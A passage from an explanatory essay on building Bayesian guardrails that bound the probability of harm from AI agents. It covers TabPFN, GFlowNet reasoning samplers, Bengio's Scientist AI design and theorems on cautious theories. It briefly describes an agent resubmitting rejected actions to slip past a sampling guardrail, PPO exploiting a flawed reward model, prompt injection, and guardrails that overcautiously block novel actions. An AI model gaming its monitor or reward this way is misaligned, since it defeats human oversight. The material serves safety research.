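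The training loss is a poor indicator of whether the network has learned the rare cases. An output of 0.0117 has an expected loss of 0.00800, and an output of 0.0027, which leaves out theory C, has an expected loss of 0.00808. This loss also stops falling at σ², which nobody knows in advance, whereas trajectory balance has a known target of zero. A logarithmic loss is more sensitive. We draw a theory and then an outcome, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to that outcome. Its expected value is also lowest at the posterior predictive, but leaving out C raises it by about 13% instead of 1%.

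If a guardrail takes 100 fresh draws from a sampler for each proposal, an agent could resubmit a rejected action until a batch happened to contain no C. A network trained to output the average gives the same answer each time, so resubmitting doesn't help. But if the sampler that supplied its training data never produced C, the network learns the answer 0.0027, and more draws from that sampler can't correct it.

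### Prior-fitted networks

A prior-fitted network predicts outcomes directly, without a posterior sampler. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) describes the training. A program draws a theory from a prior chosen by the designers and uses the theory to generate a table of examples. The network receives most of the examples with their outcomes and is trained with a logarithmic loss to predict the outcomes of the rest. After millions of such tables, it approximates the posterior predictive for a new table without further training.

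This approach is close to neural posterior estimation, which also trains on simulated data, but the network predicts an outcome instead of a theory. In the earlier example, about 4,000 of the 100,000 simulations produced the observed data (3,600 under theory A, 360 under B and 40 under C). If the program also simulated the risky action each time, harm would follow in 3.6, 7.2 and 36 of these cases respectively, on average, for a total of 46.8 in 4,000, or 0.0117. The network learns this frequency without computing a likelihood or representing any theory explicitly.

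The simulator chooses the theories, so C can't gradually drop out during training, as it can with a GFlowNet, which learns which theories to sample. The network could still learn C's contribution badly because it depends on so few simulations.

TabPFN, from the company Prior Labs, is the best-known family of these networks. Its theories are mostly structural causal models, which are causal graphs with an equation for each variable. *TabClustPFN* (2026) reports about 130 million synthetic data sets in its training and describes a prior that imitates the complications of real tables, such as interacting variables, uneven noise and a mixture of numbers and categories.

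Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes a network with three stages. It first processes each column to learn how the values are distributed. It then compresses each row into a single list of numbers. In the last stage, the network shares information among the rows with known outcomes and uses those rows to predict the outcome of each remaining row. Compressing the rows makes large tables practical, because the amount of computation in the last stage no longer depends on the number of columns.

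The first TabPFN handled 1,000 rows and 100 columns. TabPFN-3.5, which Prior Labs released in September 2026, has 220 million parameters and handles a million rows and 6,000 columns. It can process the known rows once, store the result, then predict new rows in well under a second. According to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), it ranks first on TabArena, a continuously updated benchmark that Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) built from curated real data sets. The model leads TabFM, the next-best network of its kind, by 84 Elo points, which on the usual Elo scale means it would do better about 62% of the time. It also takes a tenth of the time TabFM does. Its lead over AutoGluon, a system that tunes and combines many conventional methods, is 130 points, or about 68%.

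These results show that the prior and the approximation work well together, but they don't measure the approximation separately. The benchmarks compare predictions with real outcomes, not with the exact average under Prior Labs' prior, which nobody can compute. One sign of approximation error is that TabPFN-3 by default averages its predictions over eight differently arranged and rescaled versions of the same table. An exact average that treated all columns alike would not depend on their order, so rearranging them would not improve the predictions. More encouragingly, Prior Labs also reports first place on ScoringBench, which scores the whole predicted distribution instead of a single best guess.

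TabPFN-3.5 performs worse when the new rows come from a different source than the known ones. BeyondArena, a harder benchmark, includes tasks such as predicting outcomes at a later date or at a hospital missing from the training data. Carefully tuned ensembles of ordinary neural networks still lead on these tasks and on very large tables, although TabPFN-3.5 matches the best methods on tables of up to 100,000 rows. The basic training procedure uses one theory to generate both the known and the unknown rows, and a new hospital may not fit that assumption. Prior Labs responded partly by adjusting the synthetic prior towards grouped data.

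Changing the prior is the natural remedy, because all of a prior-fitted network's assumptions come from its prior. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) ties TabPFN's uncertainty estimates closely to its designed prior. *Survival In-Context* (2026) extends the method to survival analysis, where the outcome is the time until an event and some records end before the event happens. This required designing a new prior over such data sets and training a network on it.

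The method has two gaps as a general guardrail. The network outputs a probability without a theory to explain it, so a person who doubts a low risk estimate has nothing to inspect. More fundamentally, the method requires a program that can generate complete examples from the prior. Programs can do this for tables, but nobody has a simulator that samples whole worlds and the documents people would write in them.

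### Reasoning chains as latent variables

Most questions depend on only a small part of any theory. Let z stand for that part, such as an intermediate fact or a chain of reasoning. The answer is then an average over z:

P(y|x) = Σ P(z|x) P(y|x,z)

The notation here omits the data D, but all the probabilities depend on them. A latent variable is a quantity, such as z, that affects the answer but does not appear in the data. The equation helps when both factors on the right are easier to estimate than the answer, for example when a long calculation splits into simple steps.

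Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models*, applied this idea to language models. In their version, x is a question, y is its answer, and z is a chain of reasoning in words. A language model can easily score a finished text that contains all three. But it writes from left to right, so it cannot easily sample the chains that best connect a given question to a given answer. Hu and colleagues therefore used the model's probability for the chain and answer together as the reward for a GFlowNet:

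R(z) = P(z|x) P(y|x,z)

The first factor acts as the chain's prior and the second as its likelihood. The sampler started as a copy of the language model and was trained with a form of sub-trajectory balance. Its training chains came from its own output distribution, a flattened version of that distribution, and a store of earlier chains. Text written from left to right has only one construction path, so this method avoids the problem of multiple paths.

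The sampler received only the question as input, because the answers to new questions are unknown. The known answers were used in the reward. Training with this reward changes the model's predictions as well as sampling from them. Suppose a model uses a careless method 80% of the time and a careful method 20% of the time, and the methods give the right answer with probability 0.1 and 0.9 respectively. The model is then right 26% of the time. The reward for each method is the probability that the model uses it and gets the right answer, which is 0.08 for the careless method and 0.18 for the careful one. A sampler trained to choose methods in proportion to these rewards uses the careful method 69% of the time and is right 65% of the time. On unseen questions, the improvement depends on whether the sampler has learned to recognise where the careful method applies.

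Hu and colleagues tested how closely a language model can match a known distribution by asking GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, for random whole numbers between 0 and 100. Its answers were far from uniform, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 3.37. GFlowNet training reduced this to about 0.0001. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that maximises reward, taught the model to give valid numbers but left their frequencies highly uneven, because every valid number earned the same reward.

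In another test, a smaller model had to write the missing fourth sentence of a five-sentence story. An ordinary language model has trouble with this because it does not account for the ending. The GFlowNet version scored 0.184 on similarity to the original sentence, compared with 0.094 for supervised training and 0.081 for prompting alone.

The reasoning tests used GPT-J again. In one, the model classified sentences from film reviews as fact or opinion after training on only a few labelled examples. The sampler wrote ten short reasons for each new sentence, the original model gave an answer for each reason, and the majority answer was the final one. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

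| Method | 10 examples | 20 examples | 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 61.3 | 61.8 | 65.8 |
| Supervised training | 64.3 | 69.1 | 89.7 |
| GFlowNet training | 71.4 | 81.1 | 87.7 |
| GFlowNet, then supervised training | 75.2 | 78.7 | 89.9 |

Sampling reasons helped most when examples were scarce. With 50 examples, supervised training alone did slightly better than GFlowNet training alone.

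The largest gains came in arithmetic. The model had to add and subtract several numbers with a calculator that could handle only two at a time, so it had to plan the steps. Training used 50 worked solutions and 1,000 problems with answers but no steps, all with three or four numbers.

| Method | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 examples in the prompt | 35.5 | 21.0 | 10.5 |
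| Supervised training | 72.1 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
| PPO | 30.6 | 13.7 | 5.6 |
| GFlowNet training | 95.2 | 75.4 | 40.7 |

PPO found texts that earned high rewards without using the calculator correctly. The reward came from a language model whose scores did not reliably separate good reasoning from bad, and PPO exploited the errors. A sampler that spreads its output over all high-scoring chains depends less on any one error, and Hu and colleagues give this as the reason for its better results.

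Except in the random-number test, these experiments measure how useful the answers are, not how accurate the averages are, because nobody could list all the chains and compute the exact posterior. Hu and colleagues note that their method improves how a model uses its knowledge but does not correct that knowledge, so false beliefs and badly calibrated probabilities remain.

The probabilities also don't measure what a guardrail needs. P(z|x) is the probability that a language model would write a certain text, not the probability that the text is true, so a common misconception can be very likely. If a model can express one argument in twenty ways and another in only two, the first may get more weight just because it can be worded in more ways.

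### Majority voting

A simpler way to use reasoning chains is to have a language model answer the same question several times and take the most common answer. Hu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that combining the conclusions of several chains improves predictions, and they took such a vote on the film reviews.

Each answer is a draw from the average over chains, by the same argument that applied to theories. A vote then picks the most probable answer under that average, but it cannot correct the distribution that the chains are sampled from. Suppose all wrong answers agree in the example with the careless and careful methods. A single answer from the original model is right 26% of the time, but a vote over eleven answers would be right only about 4% of the time, and a larger vote would be right even less often. With chains from the trained sampler, a vote over eleven answers would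 be right about 86% of the time.

For a guardrail, the winning answer is the wrong summary of the votes. In the running example, "no harm" is the more likely outcome under A and B and on average, so it would win practically every vote. The proportion of votes for harm is more informative, but counting outcomes is an inefficient way to estimate the probability of harm. Ten answers would include no votes for harm about 89% of the time. Averaging the probability of harm that each chain implies makes better use of the same chains, although ten chains would still usually miss a rare theory like C.

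### From whole theories to statements

In the 2025 version of Scientist AI, the inference machine would be a neural network trained to answer questions using synthetic examples from the world model, which generates theories. This is the arrangement from the start of this section, on a much larger scale. The nearer-term plan was to fine-tune an existing language model to propose explanations and to use it as a guardrail.

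*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reorganised the design around individual statements. A statement is a sentence, formula or piece of code that is either true or false, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". A network called the Predictor takes a statement y and a context x, and estimates the posterior probability that y is true. The posterior still averages over causal theories, but neither of the design's networks has to write out a complete theory.

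The Predictor can give its estimate directly, or it can use a second network, the Explainer, which proposes a few unobserved statements that might matter to the question. The slower method works as follows:

1. The Explainer proposes a set of statements, possibly with an order or a graph that shows how they depend on one another.
2. The Predictor assigns each statement a probability, given the context and the statements before it, and the system draws whether it is true or false.
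3. The Predictor estimates the probability of y given these truth values.
4. The system repeats this with other sets of statements and averages the results.

Bengio and colleagues compare the direct estimate to quick intuition and the slower method to deliberate reasoning. In their example, a direct guess at whether a mathematical conjecture is true may be unreliable, but a proof sketch breaks the question into claims that are easier to judge.

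In the running example, let s be the statement that the mechanism described by theory C is real. If s is true, the probability of harm is 0.9, and if it is false, the average over A and B is about 0.0027. The Predictor should give s a probability of 0.01, which leads to

0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.0027 = 0.0117

Random draws can again miss the case where s is true, since s would be false in all of 100 draws 37% of the time. With only one statement, the system could evaluate both cases and weight them, which gives 0.0117 without sampling. Twenty statements have about a million combinations of truth values, so some sampling becomes hard to avoid.

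In this design, the Explainer proposes statements to consider, and the Predictor estimates how probable they are. In the method of Hu and colleagues, a sampler that generated a certain chain too often would distort the answer. Here, proposing s more often does not make it more probable, because the probability comes from the Predictor. If the Predictor's probabilities were perfectly consistent, any set of statements would lead to the same average, and the Explainer would add nothing. The Explainer is useful because a real network's direct estimate can differ from its step-by-step estimate. If the direct estimate is 0.003 and the calculation through s gives 0.0117, at least one of the Predictor's probabilities is wrong, and training can penalise the difference.

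Consistency does not guarantee accuracy, though. A Predictor that gave s a probability of 0.0001 would get about 0.0028 from the calculation, and if its direct estimate were also 0.0028, there would be no disagreement to correct. Evidence about s has to come from the data. The Explainer also has to propose s, and it can miss a statement just as a sampler can miss a theory.

People can check the proposed statements. A reviewer who reads that the estimate depends on s could ask the Predictor for the probability of s in other contexts and compare it with independent evidence. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the statements reveal only what the network can put into words. Its internal calculations could still contain information that never appears in a statement.

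### Recording who said what

Most of the data available to a general predictor is text, and much of that text is mistaken, biased or dishonest. Bengio and colleagues therefore want to convert all training data into two kinds of record. Direct measurements, the results of completed computations, and proven statements count as facts. Everything else is recorded as a statement made by a particular source, with its author, place of publication and date. They call this epistemic contextualization. In one of their examples, the Flat Earth Society's FAQ claims that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The Predictor can learn from the fact that the society made this claim without treating the claim as true.

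Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, use the example of a company that states that its product is safe. The strength of this evidence depends on how much more likely the company is to say so if the product is safe than if it isn't. Suppose the product has an 80% chance of being safe, and the company would call it safe 99% of the time if it were and 90% of the time if it weren't. By Bayes' rule, the statement raises the probability of safety only from 80% to 81%. The same statement from an independent laboratory that correctly identifies both safe and unsafe products 90% of the time would raise it to 97%.

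A network that only learned to imitate the company's statements would instead learn that the company calls its products safe about 97% of the time. To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues require the Explainer to include "X is true" among its proposals whenever a question involves someone's claim that X. The truth of X is then a latent variable that the Predictor must estimate to explain why the source made the claim. Without this rule, training on records of speech would give the Predictor little practice in judging whether claims are true.

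The same format handles text that is neither true nor false. "Hello!" becomes a record that someone said "Hello!", and a moral claim becomes a record that someone made it. Bengio and colleagues also expect the format to give some protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document. The Predictor would receive the instructions as something a source wrote, not as a command. But an attacker who could manipulate the conversion, or a large part of the data, might still succeed.

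It is less certain that the Predictor would learn to use "X is true" to mean that X is true. The argument in favour is that a true statement can explain many observations at once. If a compound has some property, that fact can account for measurements, papers by unconnected authors and translations into several languages. A theory without the fact would have to explain each separately, so a prior that favours short descriptions would give it a lower probability.

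However, "Most educated people would say X" could explain many of the same records. The two meanings differ where measurements contradict accepted opinion, so the data can distinguish them best in fields with many measurements. In politics or history, where few records would count as direct facts, the Predictor would have to apply a distinction it learned in other fields. Bengio and colleagues treat the success of this generalisation as an assumption that experiments should test. They suggest checking whether answers stay the same when a question is paraphrased or translated, and whether they change appropriately when "X" is replaced with "someone said X".

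### What the 2026 design leaves open

Bengio and colleagues explain what each part should achieve in more detail than how to build it. For contextualization, they give requirements and examples but no finished algorithm. This gap is substantial because a program would have to decide, for billions of documents, what counts as a measurement and who is making which claim. They propose recording doubtful cases as claims instead of facts.

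The training objective is also open. It must be zero when the Predictor matches the posterior on every question and positive otherwise, and training must never reward the Predictor for its answers' effects on the world. Many losses could meet these conditions in principle. The losses in the earlier sections train a sampler to match a score that a computer can calculate for each theory. For statements about the whole world, someone would first have to find an equivalent score, or a set of consistency conditions that only the posterior satisfies.

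The accuracy claims apply in the limit of enough data and computation. Bengio and colleagues leave quantifying the error of a Predictor with a limited budget to future work. They recommend safety margins and refusing to answer when the error might be large. They also give a separate theorem about how rarely training would produce a dangerous Predictor.

They also argue that the design could be at least as capable as today's language models. The converted data contain everything in the original text plus information about its source, so the Predictor could in principle recover ordinary text prediction by estimating the probability of statements about which word comes next. They call this an engineering requirement and have not verified that current training methods meet it.

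The 2026 paper reports no experiments. Lu and Bengio describe Scientist AI through its design requirements and explain how the Predictor could supervise an AI agent. If the agent proposed a software patch, for example, the Predictor would estimate the chances that it fixes the fault, that it interrupts an essential service and that it creates a new weakness. Separate software would compare these estimates with fixed thresholds. Lu and Bengio combine this with access controls, monitoring and independent checks, so that safety would not depend on the Predictor alone.

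Existing results support parts of the design. TabPFN shows that one network can approximate averages over a very large set of theories when a program can simulate them. The experiments by Hu and colleagues show that sampled reasoning can improve a language model's answers. Neither tests whether a network can use records of who made a claim to learn the probability that it is true.

LawZero, Bengio's non-profit research organisation, could test this without first building the whole system. Bengio and colleagues suggest an experiment in which an existing language model is fine-tuned on contextualized data, to see whether it reasons more accurately and behaves more safely than the original. They do not intend to start the final Predictor from such a model, because it has already learned to imitate people. A good result would therefore support the training method, but a poor one would be harder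 to interpret, because habits from the original training might have caused it.

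## Bounding the probability of harm when the true theory is unknown

Even an exact average over theories can badly understate the risk of an action, because only one of the theories is true. In the running example, the average is 0.0117, but the actual risk is 0.001 if A is true and 0.9 if C is true. A guardrail that compares the average with a threshold of 0.02 would allow the action in both cases.

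Averaging is a sensible way to limit total harm over many decisions, at least if the posteriors are accurate. C would be true in about one of 100 situations like this one. But people who deploy a powerful AI system may want assurance about the one world they live in.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with an imagined committee of wise people. Each member has a theory that fits the data equally well, and one of them is right, but nobody knows which one. Averaging their predictions gives each member an equal vote, which fails if the correct member is outnumbered. For example, if nine of ten members give harm a probability of 0 and the tenth, who is right, gives it 0.9, the average is only 0.09. The highest probability any member gives, however, is always at least as high as the correct member's. Real theories are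 not all equally plausible, so a useful bound has to exclude the far-fetched ones without excluding the true one.

Bengio had suggested such a rule in the February 2024 blog post. If any plausible theory predicts that an action would cause major harm, the AI should not take it. He did not say exactly how plausible a theory had to be. The later paper gives two precise versions of the rule, one for independent observations and one for observations of any kind. In each case, it proves that the true risk is no higher than the risk predicted by a cautious theory, meaning one that is still plausible and predicts a high probability of harm.

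The proofs treat harm as a binary event and assume that the true theory, written τ*, is one of the candidate theories and has a prior above zero. Developers would need a source of data that carries information about harm, but not an explicit rule that defines it. Bengio and colleagues leave building that source to future work.

### Independent observations

As the first section mentioned, the posterior concentrates on the true theory if the observations are independent draws from it. To see why, compare τ* with one rival theory τ after t observations z₁ to z_t:

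log [P(τ*|D) / P(τ|D)] = log [P(τ*) / P(τ)] + Σ log [P(zᵢ|τ*) / P(zᵢ|τ)]

The first term on the right is the advantage that the prior gives one theory over the other. Each term in the sum is random, but its mean is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from τ* to τ, which is positive whenever the two theories assign different probabilities to the observations. The sum therefore grows without limit, and the rival's posterior goes to zero.

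Suppose C is true, and each new observation favours C over A by 0.1 on average on this logarithmic scale. A starts out 90 times as probable as C, which is a lead of 4.5. C would become as probable as A after about 45 observations and 100 times as probable after about 91.

For a finite list of theories, we can repeat this argument for each rival. On an infinite list, the rivals might together keep part of the posterior even as each one's share shrinks to zero. To rule this out, suppose we pick a theory at random from the prior and generate data from it. A result by Joseph Doob implies that the posterior will converge to the chosen theory with probability 1. If it had a positive chance of failing to converge for even one theory with a positive prior, the overall chance of failure would be positive too, which contradicts the result. This argument works only if the theories can be numbered 1,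 2, 3 and so on, because in a continuum, such as all the possible biases of a coin, each theory can have a prior of zero.

There is therefore a point after which τ* is always the most probable theory, and from then on a simple bound holds. Write h(τ) for the harm probability of an action under theory τ, and let τ̃ be the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability. By definition,

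P(τ̃|D) h(τ̃) ≥ P(τ*|D) h(τ*)

Since τ* is at least as probable as τ̃, this inequality can hold only if h(τ̃) ≥ h(τ*), so the harm probability under τ̃ is an upper bound on the true risk. The turning point depends on the posteriors, not the action, so the bound holds after that point for every action an agent might propose.

In the running example, the products are 0.0009 for A, 0.0018 for B and 0.0090 for C. C has the largest product, so it is the cautious theory, and the bound is 0.9. If A is true, this is 900 times too high, but more data would correct it. Once B's posterior fell below about 0.05 and C's below about 0.001, A would have the largest product, and the bound would equal the true risk of 0.001. More data would not correct the bound in this way for a completely harmless action. If the risk under A were exactly zero, A's product would also be zero, so another theory would always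 have the largest product, however improbable it became.

Nobody can tell from the data whether the turning point has passed. Suppose the data had left C with a posterior of 0.001, with A still ten times as probable as B. The products for A, B and C would then be about 0.0009, 0.0018 and 0.0009, so B would be the cautious theory and the bound would be 0.02. If C were true, the real risk would be 45 times the bound. Bengio and colleagues do not prove how fast the posterior converges in general, but they note that such guarantees are available under further assumptions, such as a limit on how much the log ratios vary.

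The theorem also requires all theories to make different predictions about the observations. The chain and the fork from the first section violate this requirement if the data come from passive observation, so the ratio of their posteriors never changes.

### A floor under the truth's posterior

An agent's observations are rarely independent, because its actions depend on what it saw before and affect what it sees next. Without independence, the posterior may never concentrate on the true theory. For instance, if two theories disagree only about the first observation, that observation would shift the posterior and later ones would not change it.

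A weaker guarantee still holds. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior:

P(τ*|D) ≥ δ P(τ*) at all times

If C is true, its prior of 0.1 and a δ of 0.05 give a floor of 0.005.

The proof tracks the reciprocal of the posterior, W = 1/P(τ*|D). When a new observation z arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies the posterior of τ* by P(z|τ*)/P(z|D), where P(z|D) is the posterior predictive probability of z. It therefore multiplies W by P(z|D)/P(z|τ*). Since z comes from τ*, the expected new value of W is

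Σ P(z|τ*) × W × P(z|D)/P(z|τ*) = W × Σ P(z|D) ≤ W

The sum covers only the observations that are possible under τ*, so the probabilities P(z|D) add up to at most 1. W therefore never rises on average, which makes it a supermartingale. The calculation doesn't require the observations to be independent.

In the running example, W starts at 10 for theory C because C's prior is 0.1. The data have a probability of 0.004 under C and 0.040 on average over the three theories, so W rises to 10 × 0.040/0.004 = 100, the reciprocal of C's posterior of 0.01. If C is true, a rise this large is possible but must be rare.

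In 1939, Jean Ville published an inequality showing that if a supermartingale is never negative and starts at W₀, the chance that it ever reaches a level λ is at most W₀/λ. Bengio and colleagues explain this with share prices. Suppose a share costs 10 and its price never rises on average. If it had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 200, an investor who bought it and planned to sell at 200 would receive more than 10 on average, which is impossible. For theory C, a W of 200 corresponds to a posterior of 0.005, so the chance of the posterior ever falling that low is at most 5%.

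The 5% applies to the whole future, not to each observation or action, so a guardrail could check millions of actions without raising the chance that the guarantee ever fails above 5%. However, this is the chance of failure over the data that C might generate, before anyone has seen them, not the probability that the guarantee has failed given the data that actually arrived.

No general argument can raise the floor on the true theory's posterior by much. Suppose the true theory has a prior of 0.1 and gives a certain first observation a probability of 0.05, while its only rival gives that observation a probability of 1. If the two theories assign the same probabilities to all later observations, there is a 5% chance that the true theory's posterior drops to 0.0055 and stays there.

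### Two bounds on the true risk

The first bound follows from the floor by division. The true risk h(τ*) is the product P(τ*|D) h(τ*) divided by P(τ*|D). The product cannot exceed the largest such product for any theory, and with probability at least 1 − δ the divisor is never below δ P(τ*). Therefore

h(τ*) ≤ max P(τ|D) h(τ) / (δ P(τ*))

If the truth has a prior of 0.1 and δ is 0.05, the bound in the running example is 0.0090/0.005 = 1.8, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. More data would lower the bound, but even if the posterior concentrated entirely on A, the bound would still be 0.001/0.005 = 0.2, or 200 times the risk under A.

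The second bound is usually much tighter, because it uses the harm probabilities themselves and considers only a set of plausible theories. With the theories ranked from most to least probable, a theory belongs to the set if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The parameter α lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller α lets in more theories.

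| Theory | Posterior | Combined posterior | Ratio | In the set if α = 0.05 | In the set if α = 0.0049 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.091 | Yes | Yes |
| C | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.01 | No | Yes |
| Bound on harm | | | | 0.02 | 0.9 |

If α is less than δ P(τ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ the set always contains the true theory. The reason is that the combined posterior never exceeds 1, so every theory with a posterior of at least α is in the set. The truth's posterior stays above α as long as it stays above its floor. It follows that

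h(τ*) ≤ max h(τ), over all τ in the plausible set

for all actions and at all times, again with probability at least 1 − δ.

The bound of 0.02 at α = 0.05 comes with a weak guarantee. If the true theory has a prior of 0.1, as C does, α = 0.05 requires a δ above 0.5, so the theorem guarantees that the bound holds with a probability of just under 50%. A 95% guarantee requires an α below 0.005, which brings C back into the set and raises the bound to 0.9.

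This bound is less sensitive to the prior than the average is. If C's prior were 0.3 instead of 0.1, with the other two scaled down to match, the average risk would triple from 0.012 to 0.036, but the bound at α = 0.0049 would still be 0.9. However, the bound can jump when a theory enters or leaves the set. If α rose from 0.009 to 0.011, C would drop out and the bound would fall from 0.9 to 0.02, even though the action and the evidence had not changed.

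The plausible set is always finite and can be small. If α is 0.0049 and the most probable theory has a posterior of 0.90, the set has at most 22 members, even if the list contains 10¹⁸ theories. If the most probable theory had a posterior of only one in a million, the set could have about 2,800 members. Bengio and colleagues expect finding the members to be much harder than approximating the posterior.

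### Choosing α without knowing the truth

To choose α, developers need the prior of the true theory, but they don't know which theory is true. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which introduced this kind of plausible set, has the same problem. In that paper, an AI learns to imitate a human demonstrator, and each theory describes how the demonstrator might choose actions. To be conservative, the AI uses the lowest probability that any theory in the set gives to an action. The paper advises setting α a few orders of magnitude below the prior of the correct theory, and acknowledges that the programmers will have to estimate that prior.

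With a rich list of theories, α has to be extremely small. Under the prior over programs from the first section, a true theory that takes 100 bits to describe has a prior probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. For a 95% guarantee, α then has to be below 4 × 10⁻³².

Such a small α is less of a problem if the data can tell the theories apart. If a rival had the same prior as the truth, and each observation favoured the truth by 0.1 on the natural-log scale, the rival would drop out of the set after about 720 observations. Each extra bit in the description of the truth would add only about 7 observations. The serious difficulty is with theories that agree with the truth about everything observed so far and differ only about the proposed action.

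### The exploding slot machines

Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds in a simulated game with ten slot machines. Each machine has ten known features, each either 0 or 1. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features count towards the reward. Each counted feature that a machine has adds 1 to its average reward, and the actual rewards vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1. Each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible hidden lists is a theory, and all of them start out equally probable.

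The agent plays for up to 25 steps. It chooses machines with some randomness, favoring those with a high expected reward under its current posterior. If a reward exceeds the average of the best machine, the machine explodes and the agent dies. Machines with higher average rewards are therefore more dangerous. The best machine explodes half the time, a machine whose average is one lower explodes 16% of the time, and one whose average is two lower explodes 2.3% of the time.

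They compared four guardrails that estimate the harm probability in different ways. If a guardrail blocks all ten machines, the game ends.

| Guardrail | Estimate of the harm probability |
|---|---|
| Cheating | The probability under the true theory |
| Posterior predictive | The average over all theories |
| First bound | The probability under the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm |
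| Plausible set | The highest probability under any theory in the set |

The "first bound" guardrail uses the result for independent observations, although the game does not meet that result's conditions. The agent's choices depend on earlier rewards, and two different hidden lists can imply the same rewards for all ten machines.

Over 10,000 games for each setting, the cheating guardrail had no deaths when the threshold was low enough, but its death rate was moderately high at a threshold of 0.1. This is expected, because at 0.1 the guardrail allows any machine whose average is at least two below the best, and an agent that played such a machine 25 times could die in up to 44% of games. At a threshold of 0.01, the average must be at least three below the best, and the maximum death rate drops to about 3%. The posterior predictive guardrail also had no deaths at low thresholds.

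Even a perfect estimate of each action's risk therefore does not keep the total risk low. Bengio and colleagues point out that 25 actions with a harm probability of 0.1 each would kill the agent 93% of the time. A designer would have to choose the threshold based partly on the expected number of actions.

The game also illustrates how restrictive a guarantee can be. Each hidden list has a prior of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee requires an α below about 0.00005. At the start, all 1,024 lists would be in the plausible set. For most machines, at least one of those lists implies a substantial chance of an explosion, so a guardrail with a low threshold would block most machines before the agent had learned anything. Removing a list from the set would take evidence of roughly 20,000 to 1 against it. If the list is off by one about the average reward of the machine the agent is playing, gathering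 that evidence takes an average of about 20 of the 25 plays allowed. A larger α would allow more play, but the choice of theories would be arbitrary at first. With α = 0.1, the set would start with only ten of the 1,024 equally probable lists, chosen by the tie-breaking rule.

With only 1,024 theories, a computer can update every posterior exactly. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, a blog post about the paper, Bengio confirms that the experiments used settings where this was possible and says that the results were consistent with the theory. The experiments therefore tested the bounds with exact posteriors and no learned sampler, so they don't show how often a guardrail would fail if its sampler had missed a theory.

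### Overcaution

A guardrail that blocked every action would satisfy all of these theorems. The first open problem Bengio lists is whether a guardrail can avoid underestimating harm without massively overestimating it. Bengio and colleagues warn that even an arbitrarily large data set may be consistent with simple theories that wrongly predict harm.

Such theories are easy to construct by adding one exception to the true theory: if someone performs a particular new action, disaster follows. If the exception takes 20 extra bits to describe, the new theory's prior is about a millionth of the true theory's. The data cannot count against the exception until someone performs the action, so until then the ratio of their posteriors is the same.

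A millionth is far larger than 4 × 10⁻³². In the example with a 100-bit true theory, the plausible set would include every exception that takes fewer than about 104 extra bits, even when the true theory has nearly all of the posterior probability. The guardrail would then reject any new kind of action that can be described within that limit. Lowering the threshold or gathering more data about other actions would not help.

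*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) had already turned this behaviour into a safety guarantee. Its agent adds theories to a set, most probable first, until the set holds more than a fraction β of the posterior. It then chooses the plan whose worst case across the set is best. In the running example, the set would be {A, B} with β = 0.95, and it would also include C if β were 0.99 or higher.

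Cohen and Hutter consider an event that has never happened, and a theory that matches the truth until the event happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. As long as that theory is in the set, the worst case for causing the event is zero, so the agent either does something else or asks for help. They prove that the probability of the agent ever being the first to cause the event is at most

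(1 − β) / (c P(τ*))

where c is the prior of the theory with the exception divided by the prior of the truth. The proof uses the same supermartingale as the floor on the truth's posterior. If the truth has a prior of 0.1 and the exception takes 20 bits, keeping this probability below 5% requires 1 − β to be about 5 × 10⁻⁹.

The designers do not have to describe the event or know that it is possible, because the theorem applies to any event that a program can recognise within the computing limits set for the theories. However, it applies to good unprecedented events as well as bad ones, and an agent that avoids every unprecedented event would be of little use for discovering new medicines.

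### Learning from a mentor

Cohen and Hutter reduce the problem by giving the agent a mentor, either a person or an existing policy known to be safe. At each step, the agent draws one theory of the world and one theory of the mentor's behaviour from its posteriors, and calculates the reward the mentor would get if both were true. It asks the mentor to act if that reward exceeds the agent's worst-case reward by more than a random margin, or if the agent's worst-case reward is zero. This is a form of Thompson sampling in which the mentor does the exploring.

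Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, while the probability of asking for help falls to zero. In one of their examples, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads gives twice as much reward. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is, so it does not merely copy the mentor.

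Demonstrations can also help a guardrail, and Bengio and colleagues suggest them as a plausible remedy for overcaution. In the running example, suppose a mentor takes the risky action once and no harm results. That outcome had probability 0.999 under A, 0.98 under B and 0.1 under C, so C's posterior falls from 0.01 to about 0.001. This is below the limit for α = 0.0049, so C leaves the plausible set and the bound falls from 0.9 to 0.02.

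Theory B is harder to remove because it predicts only a small risk. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.01 would keep blocking the action until B had left the set too, which would take 157 harmless demonstrations in total. Even if A is true, the chance that at least one of those demonstrations causes harm is about 15%. A guardrail that used the average would allow the action after one harmless demonstration, with an estimated risk of 0.0036. Demonstrations are therefore most useful against theories that predict almost certain harm, and are a poor way to rule out a small chance of catastrophe because each one risks causing it.

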